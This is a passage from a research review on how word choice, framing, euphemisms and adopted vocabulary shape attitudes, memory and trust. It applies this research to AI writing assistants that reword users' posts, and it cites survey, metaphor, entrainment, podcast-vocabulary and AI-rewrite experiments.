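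Tversky and Kahneman called the two versions "effectively identical", but critics have disputed this. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, and the students' choices make sense. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel reported that the effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly" to the numbers. But Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had already tried adding "exactly" with larger samples and still found the effect, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of it.

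A second objection, from Craig McKenzie and Shlomi Sher, is that people's choice of description carries information even when the facts are the same. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. A listener who draws that inference is not being irrational. If an official describes a programme by the number of deaths, listeners may be right to suspect that he thinks poorly of it.

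The effect is real, at least for this problem. Laboratories reran the problem in 36 samples for a replication project published in 2014 and found the effect again, at about half its original size. The objections concern what the effect reveals about people's reasoning. If McKenzie and Sher are right, readers of AI-edited text may take a hint from a word that the writer didn't choose.

### Swapping one political term

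The General Social Survey, which has interviewed American adults since the 1970s, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984 it has randomly given some people one set of names for the problems and others a different set. In *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (2006), Smith combined 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 answers for each pair of names. The table shows how many more people answered "too little" with the standard name than with the alternative.

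| Standard name | Alternative | Difference in "too little" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
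| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

In all 15 surveys, the share of people who thought the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor" was 38 to 47 percentage points higher than the share who thought it spent too little on "welfare". In 1985, for example, the shares were 64.7% and 19.3%.

"Welfare" and "the poor" don't mean quite the same thing, which may partly explain why swapping one for the other turned a large majority into a small minority. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, argued that "welfare" also makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. In the 1984 survey, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to say their taxes were too high, whereas people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to say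 so. (The link between welfare and taxes vanished in 1985, but Smith treated this as a fluke because the link had appeared in most other years.) He also tested whether "welfare" is a code word for race, and found that racial attitudes predicted answers to both questions equally well. Somebody can consistently want the government to do more for poor people and think that its existing programmes waste money, so the two questions may have measured two different opinions.

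Some of the other pairs aren't synonyms either. "Halting the rising crime rate" implies that crime is rising and that the rise will be stopped, while "law enforcement" implies neither. The advantage of the longer phrase shrank after 1994, and Smith suggests this may be because people realised that crime was no longer rising.

The wording changes at the bottom of the table made little difference. "The military, armaments, and defense" sounds much more warlike than "national defense", yet even with more than 29,000 answers Smith couldn't distinguish the difference in responses from chance. Dictionary definitions would have been a poor guide to which swaps mattered. An assistant that replaces "landlord" with "property owner" might therefore change people's answers about rents a lot or not at all, and finding out would take an experiment.

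Experiments on climate wording have also had mixed results. In 2011, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz reported a survey of 2,267 Americans in which 74% thought "climate change" was happening and 68% thought "global warming" was. Almost all the difference came from Republicans, of whom 60% believed in climate change and 44% in global warming. Among Democrats, the figure was about 87% for both. However, the "climate change" version asked whether the world's temperature had been "changing", while the "global warming" version asked whether it had been "going up". A person who believes that temperatures vary naturally can say yes to the first and no to the second without contradiction.

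The same year, Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick instead asked how serious the problem was. Americans overall rated "global warming" and "climate change" as equally serious, and so did people in 31 European countries. In the American survey, Republicans considered "climate change" more serious and Democrats considered "global warming" more serious, so the two effects cancelled out.

Campaigners in the United States have argued about whether to call immigrants "illegal" or "undocumented". Jennifer Merolla, Karthick Ramakrishnan and Chris Haynes tested these terms, along with "unauthorized", in survey questions about legalisation. They reported in 2013 that the choice of term had little effect on which policies people supported, and that the way the question described the policy mattered more. Perhaps most Americans have heard these terms so often that they know who is meant and already have an opinion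 about them. "Undocumented" may still affect how people feel about the immigrants, or what they think of the person using the word, without changing their views on policy.

A more basic problem with using these results to predict how AI tools affect people's attitudes is that, in most of the experiments, the word was part of the question that measured the attitude. When support for more spending is 45 points lower for "welfare", people may just have answered a different question without changing their minds. To show that a word changes an attitude, researchers have to expose people to different words and then ask everyone the same question.

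### A verb in a question about a car crash

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer tested how wording affects memory rather than political opinion. In their first experiment, 45 students watched films of traffic accidents and estimated how fast the cars had been going. Students who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other estimated just over 40 miles per hour on average. The average was 34 when the verb was "hit" and just under 32 when it was "contacted".

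This first experiment has the same weakness as the welfare question, because the verb was in the question people were answering. A student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 might take "smashed" as a hint and choose the higher number, even if they remembered the film as well as everyone else.

Loftus and Palmer therefore showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit" instead, and didn't ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group that hadn't been asked about speed.

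So a single verb affected people's answers a week later, to a question that didn't contain it. Most people in the "smashed" group, 34 of 50, still correctly said there was no glass. It is debatable whether the other 16 remembered the film differently because of the verb. They may have remembered the crash being described as a smash and inferred that there was probably glass. In that case their answer would still be wrong, but they wouldn't have lost their original memory of the film.

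A chat assistant could have a similar effect when it rewords what a user says. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord "raised his voice" during an argument, and the assistant begins its reply with "When he shouted at you". If she later has to describe the argument to a tribunal, she may remember it as worse than it was. But unlike the students, she was there, and she first described it in her own words, which may help her remember them.

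### Crime as a beast or a virus

The closest thing to a test of how single words affect political attitudes is a series of experiments on metaphors. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" its neighbourhoods. The other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods, with the same crime figures. Everyone then suggested, in their own words, what Addison should do. Among those who gave a usable answer, 74% of the beast group emphasised enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest of each group emphasised social reform, such as better schools or less poverty.

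In a second experiment, the reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was nearly as large, at 71% against 54%. In a third, participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. This made no difference, so having a beast or virus in mind wasn't enough. The metaphor affected which aspect of the problem people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret the information that follows it.

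Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. When asked to underline the most influential part of the report, only 3% of the students in the first experiment chose the metaphor, and most chose the statistics. Similarly, few writers who used slanted autocomplete thought it had affected their argument.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that the report with only one word changed still contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could support either metaphor. They wrote a version without these phrases and added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". They also measured some participants' policy preferences before they read the report. Participants ranked five policies from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's later study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013),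 instead of suggesting their own.

In four experiments, one with 253 Dutch participants and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans, Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor. In the largest, support for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 averaged 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading the report did make a difference. In the second experiment, average support for enforcement rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 after, whichever word people had read. The rise isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because people were asked first about the country's ten largest cities and then about a city where crime was rising quickly, so they may have sensibly recommended different things.

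In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that the effect existed but Steen and colleagues had misclassified an answer. One of the five policies was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted this as enforcement, because people in 2011 had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). In 2014, a new group rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform and reanalysed the relevant third of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment together with a new one of their own. With the new classification, 34.0% of people who read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read "virus". With the old classification, the effect in the same data was in the opposite direction.

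The new ratings are a legitimate reason to reclassify the policy, but a result that reverses when one answer changes category is not very strong evidence. Most of the pattern came from neighbourhood watch, which 32% of the virus group and 20% of the beast group chose. The beast group was also somewhat more likely to choose jobs and welfare programmes (24% against 18%), which is hard to explain if "beast" makes people want enforcement.

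Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran a cleaner test in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read "beast" and 53.4% of those who read "virus". The effect is small (*d* of about 0.18), and the gap is less than half the one they found in 2011. They had originally described the metaphor's influence as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in the new test the gap between the parties was 22 points, compared with fewer than 8 between the metaphors.

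Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, used the original open question and reported a successful replication. Their result doesn't settle much, because they had only 115 participants and about a quarter of the answers mixed enforcement and reform equally. The result was statistically significant when they left those answers out and tested only for an effect in the predicted direction, but not when they analysed all the answers as the original study had.

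Together, the experiments suggest that a metaphor can shift people's preferences about crime slightly, if at all. If an AI tool described crime as a "beast" in somebody's post, the effect would probably be far smaller than the 2011 figures suggest.

### Political framing in general

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, framing had medium-sized effects (conventionally a *d* of about 0.5) on political attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames.

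The average for attitudes is larger than the shift of about 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found with slanted autocomplete, but the two aren't directly comparable. The meta-analysis covers different types of framing, and a news article that emphasizes different facts gives people more reason to change their minds than a different noun does, so the average would poorly predict the effect of a rewrite that only replaced "landlord".

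In an experiment, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. People were more likely to say yes if the question mentioned free speech, and less likely if it mentioned the risk of violence. When it mentioned both, they mostly answered in line with their own values. Competition between frames might matter because a frame seems to work partly by making people forget a consideration they would otherwise have cared about, and someone who reminds them of it can undo the effect.

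Talking to other people can also remove a framing effect. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read articles about campaign finance that emphasised either free speech or the influence of special interests. The articles affected opinions, except among people who then discussed the issue in a group that included readers of both articles. Even without a discussion, the effect was gone ten days later. In another study, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese could still detect the framing effect of a news article after two weeks.

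A writing assistant's influence therefore depends partly on whether its users encounter other wording. A user who reads several newspapers and argues with her neighbours will come across many ways of describing rents, and one rewrite is unlikely to have much lasting influence on her. But if her email, word processor and chat assistant all suggest the same term, she may encounter fewer competing descriptions.

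### People whose own words were replaced

All of these experiments gave people somebody else's wording to read or hear. None replaced a term that a person had chosen and then measured that person's attitude. This is a large gap because writers differ from readers in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger.

A writer has already described the issue herself, so her draft can act as a competing frame. If she wrote "landlord", she presumably has the usual associations with landlords in mind, and "property owner" may not remove them. People who read about the fictional city of Addison knew only what they read in the report. Their view of the city should be easier to influence than a tenant's view of the landlord she pays every month.

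A writer also has less reason than a reader to treat the wording as evidence. If a journalist describes crime as a beast, readers may infer that he knows something about how bad it is. The writer knows that the word came from software with no firsthand knowledge of crime on her street. She might still assume that the tool's term is more accurate or respectable and start to think in those terms, especially if she isn't confident about her writing.

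On the other hand, she may come to treat the published term as her own, as people in the choice blindness experiments did with altered answers. A swapped noun is also harder to argue with than a reversed answer, since it contains no position she could reject.

An experiment could compare how rewording affects writers and readers. Researchers would ask a thousand people to write a short post about rents using the word "landlord", then return each post either unchanged or with "landlord" replaced by "property owner". A thousand strangers would read the same posts, with half of them seeing each version. Everyone would then say whether the city should limit how much rents can rise each year, a question that contains neither term. If the replacement changed the readers' answers but not the writers', research on framing would be a good guide to how AI editing affects an audience but a poor guide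 to how it affects the people who use it.

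## Euphemisms, and whether users adopt an assistant's vocabulary

A euphemism refers to the same thing as a harsher term but has different associations. In the 2000s, American officials called the waterboarding of prisoners "enhanced interrogation", and critics called it torture. "Interrogation" makes people think of questions, and "enhanced" usually describes an improvement.

Many euphemisms also hide who did what to whom. Suppose a tenant writes "My landlord threw us out" and an assistant changes it to "Our tenancy ended". "Throw out" needs somebody who does it and somebody it happens to, but "end" needs neither, so the edit can leave out the landlord. The new sentence is true, so a tenant who checks it for mistakes won't find one, but it would be just as true if the tenant had chosen to leave.

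### Judgements of the action and of the speaker

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, tested euphemisms in four studies with 1,906 Americans. Participants read short statements about someone's actions that used either a milder or a harsher term, such as Emily working "at a meat processing plant" or "at a slaughterhouse" (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*).

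In Studies 1 and 2, people rated how much they agreed with each action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie. They agreed with the actions more when the statement used the milder term. But they considered both versions largely honest and easily distinguished them from lies.

In Study 3, participants rated how trustworthy and moral the speaker was and how much criticism he deserved. They rated speakers who described a well-known action in mild or harsh terms as much more moral and trustworthy than speakers who lied about it. A speaker who chooses words carefully can therefore improve people's opinion of an action and keep most of his reputation.

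In Study 4, some participants also received factual details about the events, and everyone rated only how much they agreed with the action. The choice of term still affected the ratings of people who had the details, but less so.

This suggests that euphemisms work in two ways. A reader told only that Emily works at a meat processing plant may picture her packing sausages, and so approve of a different job from the one a reader of "slaughterhouse" imagines. Knowing the facts corrects this misunderstanding. The effect that remained when readers knew the facts is more likely to come from the associations of the words themselves, unless the details left something unclear.

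Research on the word "torture" shows the same pattern. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) describes five experiments in which both liberals and conservatives reacted more negatively to "torture" than to "enhanced interrogation", even when the descriptions of the practices were identical. Three of the experiments took place in the weeks after a US Senate committee published its 2014 report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners, when the facts were being widely reported.

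A tenant who lets an assistant write "Our tenancy ended" knows what happened, so the result with factual details suggests that the euphemism would affect her less than it would affect her readers. But she may know much less about other subjects she posts about, such as a war or a new law. Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that the studies were somewhat artificial because the people and events were fictional and participants knew nothing about the speaker's motives. Knowing those motives might make readers more suspicious of a mild term.

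### Euphemisms for one's own actions

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people can do things they would normally condemn if they find a way to avoid condemning themselves, which he called moral disengagement. They might blame whoever gave the order, think of the victims as less than human, or use euphemisms for what they are doing. Bandura called this last method euphemistic labelling, which Engaging Peace's *Euphemistic labeling* defines as sanitising language to make the reality less emotionally intense. One of its examples is "servicing the target" for a bombing mission. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2014) similarly thinks the term "enhanced interrogation" eases the consciences of people whose job is to hurt prisoners.

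The experimental evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. Bandura often cited a 1975 study led by Edward Diener, in which people were more aggressive towards someone when the researchers presented the session as a game than when they called the acts aggression. But the word "game" also implies that the other person has agreed to play, so it may have changed what participants thought they were allowed to do. Questionnaire studies have found that people who score higher on moral disengagement tend to behave more aggressively, but these scores usually combine euphemism with Bandura's other mechanisms, so it is hard to learn much from them about euphemism alone.

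Bandura's account matters for writing assistants because people often use them to describe their own unpleasant decisions. A manager might type "I'm firing twelve people on Friday", ask for something more professional, and get "We will be making some staffing changes at the end of the week." His theory predicts that she will feel less uneasy about the dismissals after reading this. No published experiment seems to have tested that prediction with an AI tool. The manager knows all the facts, which should limit the effect, though she might welcome a way to think about them less.

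### Terms that wear out, and terms worth replacing

Euphemisms can lose their mildness. In the 1990s, Steven Pinker called this the euphemism treadmill. People replace a word because they dislike what it refers to, but they soon come to dislike the new word too, and somebody proposes another. Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as diagnostic categories. "Mental retardation" took their place and also became an insult, and in 2010 the US Congress replaced it with "intellectual disability" in many federal laws. If Pinker is right, changing the word has little lasting effect on attitudes, because people's feelings about the thing itself determine how the word sounds.

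The euphemism "special needs" may already have lost its softening effect. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues reported in 2016 that people viewed someone described as having "special needs" less favourably than someone described as having a "disability". An assistant that suggested "special needs" as the polite term would then lead readers to view the person less favourably.

On the other hand, "assistance to the poor" kept its large advantage over "welfare" through two decades of American surveys, perhaps because it never became the everyday name for the programmes and so had little chance to pick up their reputation. Frequent use seems to make euphemisms lose their mildness, so an assistant that suggests the same one to millions of people could make this happen faster than campaigners or officials could.

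Some milder terms also remove a bias. In a study published in 2010, John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff gave 516 mental health clinicians a description of a patient that called him either "a substance abuser" or someone with "a substance use disorder". The clinicians who read "abuser" agreed more that the patient was to blame and deserved punishment. The descriptions were otherwise identical, so the facts didn't justify the extra blame. Replacing a slur can help for the same reason, since a slur adds contempt for a group without adding information about the person.

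This gives a rough way to tell a useful substitution from a harmful one. Changing "substance abuser" to "person with a substance use disorder" removes a judgement but keeps the fact that the person has a drug problem. The fact that the landlord did it is lost when "threw us out" becomes "our tenancy ended". Many cases are harder because people disagree about which judgements the facts support.

Walker's (2023) dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, reports eight experiments with 4,828 people. Some of the statements they read were about changes to election rules. A liberal might say that such changes "expand voting rights", and a conservative that they "reduce election security". The neutral version was that someone wanted to "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting". Democrats and Republicans disagreed more, and judged the events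 more extremely, when each side read a description in its own language. An assistant that replaced both slogans with the neutral version might therefore reduce disagreement. But participants also considered speakers who used their own side's language more trustworthy and open-minded than neutral speakers, so a writer who accepted the edit could lose some of her allies' goodwill.

### Picking up a partner's words

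A substituted term could have more influence if the user adopts it. People constantly adopt each other's terms in conversation, which psychologists call lexical entrainment. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that people in two different conversations chose the same term for the same common object only about 10% of the time. Within a conversation, though, partners soon settle on one term.

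In experiments that Brennan ran with Herbert Clark, pairs of people who couldn't see each other talked until they had arranged identical picture cards in the same order. Some rounds included several fish, so speakers needed a longer name such as "the rainbow fish". Then the pairs went back to a set with only one fish. "The fish" would have been enough, but people kept using an object's longer name 46–52% of the time. They were more likely to keep it if they had used it for four rounds instead of one, and if they still had the same partner.

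Brennan and Clark call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of something in a particular way. People are more willing to drop the agreed name with a new partner, so someone who says "property owner" to an AI assistant may well go back to "landlord" with her neighbours.

The conversation analyst Gail Jefferson called it an embedded correction when one partner changes the other's term without drawing attention to it. In an exposed correction, the partner raises the issue openly. Brennan compared the two by having people type or speak questions to what they thought was a computer, although an experimenter was producing the answers. If someone asked which college Aida attended, the experimenter could embed the correction by answering that the *school* Aida attended was Williams, or expose it by first asking whether "college" meant "school".

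After an exposed correction, people used the system's term at the next opportunity 94% of the time when typing and 88% when speaking. After an embedded one, they used it 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking, even though the system had understood their own word. People adopted the system's term less often if they had referred to several other things in between, so part of the effect was probably that the word was fresh in their minds.

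If a user asks whether "Landlords in this city charge too much" is fair and the assistant's reply begins with "Property owners", the assistant has made an embedded correction, replacing her word without mentioning the change. But nobody is likely to feel strongly about the choice between "college" and "school", and people using a computer in the 1990s had good reason to fear that it wouldn't understand them.

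### Do people copy a computer more than a person?

That fear seems to explain why older experiments found so much copying. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviews a picture-naming game in which participants typed to an unseen partner. The partner was always a computer program that gave everyone the same replies, but some participants thought it was a person. Some objects had a usual name, such as "bench", and an acceptable name that few people would choose, such as "seat". After participants had used the usual name twice, the partner used the other one. Participants then switched to it 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer, but only 15% of the time if they thought it was a person.

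People also copied the program's words more when a start-up screen described it as a basic version with a 1987 copyright than when it described an advanced one. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) found that people copied less capable computers more in both typed and spoken conversation. An effort to be understood explains this much better than admiration for the computer's vocabulary does.

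Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, expect people's tendency to copy computers more than they copy other people to weaken with language models, because few people now worry that a chat assistant won't recognise a word like "landlord". They cite a recent experiment in which people copied their partner's sentence structures less when they believed the partner was artificial.

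Real conversations support this too. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed thousands of ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. For each of 100 common nouns, she calculated

$$P(\text{user writes it} \mid \text{ChatGPT has just written it}) - P(\text{user writes it})$$

In English, users were on average about 14 percentage points more likely than usual to write a noun when ChatGPT had just written it (0.141). In two collections of conversations between people, the figures ranged from 0.103 to 0.132. Users therefore seem to follow ChatGPT's vocabulary about as much as another person's.

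ChatGPT followed its users far more closely, with a score of 0.442. If a user writes "landlord", the reply will often contain "landlord" too, so embedded corrections may be the exception. However, the measure can't distinguish copying from staying on the subject. When a reply mentions a lease, the next question is likely to be about the lease, whoever chose the word. Blevins used conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer assistants may behave differently.

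### AI-favoured words in podcasts

The evidence so far concerns words that people use with the partner who introduced them. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that people carry into other conversations. They have since extended the study to podcasts published up to April 2026. Podcasts are useful because people in unscripted conversation mostly choose their own words, whereas a writer can paste in an AI-favoured word without adopting it.

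The researchers first had GPT models edit thousands of texts written before ChatGPT's release, and found that "delve" was the word the models added most. They then transcribed about 825,000 podcast episodes that software had classified as spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose use had followed the same course as that of "delve" for six years before the release. The models neither favoured nor avoided these words.

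Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the control predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was just over 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

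Use of "delve" then fell, and by the last six months of the data it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. People had started to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

Two smaller studies suggest the same thing. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more AI-style words such as "significant" in talks at machine learning conferences, though speakers may have read some talks from an AI-edited script. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. On a weighted average, 20 AI-favoured words became about 23% more common, while their synonyms barely changed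 in frequency. But only five of the 20 rose significantly, and two fell.

One of those five was "align", which podcasters probably say more often now because they discuss whether AI is aligned with human values. The mix of speakers also changed. Lex Fridman's show supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, so its host and guests had more influence on the later figures.

The synthetic control deals with some of these problems. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis with pretend release dates and found no comparable rise in the periods before ChatGPT existed. This makes it unlikely that the models had just picked up a trend that was already under way. The analysis can't show how the words reached the speakers, who may have chatted with an AI, read articles that other people had edited with one, or heard the words from other podcasters. *Where Should Language Sit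 in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) attributes the spread to people's tendency to copy computers more than they copy each other, but this explanation relies on the older experiments. An ordinary amount of copying by hundreds of millions of users might be enough to explain the spread.

### An experiment with mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether direct contact with a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. In a game played by 496 people, a chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant picked it out and then described it aloud. The chatbot was randomly assigned one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and used it consistently. Participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time.

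After three minutes of puzzles, the participants described new pictures for a future human player, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's words 58% of the time and the alternatives 23% of the time. When asked which label they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's vocabulary for at least a few minutes. But they were still describing pictures for the same game, where the chatbot's words had already worked, so they might not have said "mug" at home that evening to a family member who had never played it.

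### Whether the attitude comes with the word

In a 2010 review, Branigan and colleagues assert that people who adopt the same expression are likely to take on its connotations too. As evidence, they note that opponents sometimes refuse to share a term, as when one side says "fetus" and the other "unborn child". But this shows only that people expect words to influence somebody, not necessarily the speaker. A lawyer might avoid the other side's term because of how it sounds to a jury, even if using it would never change her own mind.

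The review also describes children playing a maze game who copied each other's terms but sometimes used them for different things, so two players could both say "square" and misunderstand each other. An adult could similarly start writing "property owner" but still mean what she used to mean by "landlord", with the same resentment.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether adopting an assistant's term changes the user's attitude. The euphemism studies measured attitudes, but participants read the terms in somebody else's statements. The studies of copying measured which words people used, in choices with no political significance, such as "bench" or "seat". More frequent use of "meticulous" by podcast guests is not clear evidence that their opinions changed.

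Users choose whether to adopt an assistant's term, just as some writers chose to refuse every autocomplete suggestion, so those who adopt it may already have different beliefs from those who don't. To test whether the term itself changes beliefs, researchers would have to randomly assign which term the assistant uses and compare everyone who heard each one, including those who ignored it.

People may resist the most politically loaded words. Participants in Walker's experiments distrusted speakers who used the other party's language, and a user may be equally wary of a chatbot that calls a tax cut a "giveaway to the rich". Milder substitutions are easier to miss. A user could pick up "property owner" with as little thought as the participants picked up "mug", but the effect of the term on her opinion of landlords might be too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

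## Effects on readers and on public opinion

When the woman posts "Rising rents are putting real pressure on households across our city", her neighbours never see the sentence about landlords that she wrote first, so they judge both the issue and her by the AI's version.

### Trust in the writer and persuasion by the text

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 8,798 British readers. They reused political paragraphs from their main study, pairing each writer's own paragraph with the one an AI had produced from that writer's list of reasons. As before, they left out pairs where the writer preferred their own paragraph.

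They then chose 400 pairs. In half, the two paragraphs had given earlier readers similar impressions of the writer, averaged over 20 ratings such as clarity, confidence and anger. In the other half, the AI's paragraph had changed that impression the most. The researchers call the size of this change "distortion".

The first experiment used money to measure trust. Each of 802 readers saw four paragraphs and decided how much of 20p to send to the writer of each one. They had heard that the money would triple and that the writer could send some of it back, so sending more was a sign of trust. (No writer really made this decision. The researchers paid back one and a half times whatever the reader had sent.)

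In the second experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph about each. The researchers measured how far the ratings moved towards the paragraph's side.

| Distortion | Extra money sent to AI-assisted writers | Extra movement towards the text's side |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58p | No clear difference |
| High | 2.49p | 2.87 points |
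| All paragraphs | 1.56p | 1.41 points |

Readers were randomly assigned paragraphs, so the evidence for the AI text's overall persuasive advantage is solid. Röttger and colleagues' conclusion that this advantage comes from distortion, rather than from AI assistance itself, is less certain because their measure of distortion also counts improvements. In the main study, the AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Many of the high-distortion pairs therefore probably compared a vague paragraph with a clear, informative one, which would persuade more people even if it stated the writer's position perfectly. Comparing equally clear paragraphs that differ in how extreme they sound would show whether exaggeration itself persuades people.

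Readers may also have sent more money for reasons unrelated to politics. In the main study, AI-assisted writers seemed friendlier, and the odds that readers put them in a higher income bracket were 4.4 times as high. Both impressions might affect whether a reader trusts a stranger to return the money.

The effects would probably be smaller for a polished draft than for these paragraphs, because the AI distorted impressions less when it had the writer's full text. The readers gave their second rating right after reading, so nobody knows how long the extra persuasion lasts.

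An AI that makes everybody more persuasive doesn't necessarily shift public opinion. If tenants and landlords both use it, each side's posts gain about 1.4 points of persuasion, and the gains may roughly cancel out. They are less likely to cancel out if one side uses AI much more than the other, or if the AI's edits favour one side.

### News and history in an AI's words

People also read articles that AI has reworded without the writer's approval. For *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite an article about local officials preparing for disasters with less federal help. The four versions combined a neutral or extreme tone with balanced or one-sided arguments. Forty-five Americans read each version, and another 45 people read the original.

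The rewrites barely changed how biased or trustworthy the article seemed. On a 7-point scale, average trust was between 5.20 and 5.44 for the four rewrites and 5.38 for the original. But the two rewrites with an extreme tone provoked stronger emotions. For example, average disgust was 3.36 out of 5 for both, compared with 2.62 for the original.

This may mean that people don't notice when an AI removes one side of an argument, just as few users of slanted autocomplete noticed its slant. But some participants may have hardly read the article. The researchers discarded the written answers of 115 of the 225 participants, some of which were off-topic or came from an AI. The groups were also too small to reveal modest differences. The survey asked about the article, not disaster policy, so the experiment can't show whether a rewrite changes readers' attitudes to the issue.

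*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) measured readers' attitudes. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries, from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. They then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

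People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries, which it wrote in the role of a historian and teacher, averaged 3.57 (*d* = 0.14). When the researchers gave GPT-4o liberal or conservative opinions to write from, readers averaged 3.67 and 3.36, respectively. All the summaries were factually accurate.

The result for the default summaries is the most relevant here, because nobody had asked for a slant. It suggests that an AI's ordinary choice of words and emphasis can move readers slightly. However, GPT-4o wrote its own summaries rather than editing Wikipedia's, so readers may have responded to different facts. Wikipedia may also have its own slant. The effect was not clear among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, though a small effect is harder to detect in smaller groups.

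AI versions of the news can also be less slanted than the originals. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Comet. A language model rated the slant of each article and summary. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a more neutral summary, while 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

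The browsers toned down coverage of the two parties unequally, though. They softened 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues think this may be because articles express support and hostility in different ways. Even so, somebody who read only the summaries would miss more of the praise for Republicans than of the criticism. The researchers didn't test whether this affects readers.

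### A model of opinions in a network

A reader who changes her mind after reading an AI-edited post may then write posts that an AI also edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how opinions would change through this process under certain assumptions. The model is not evidence that public opinion has changed.

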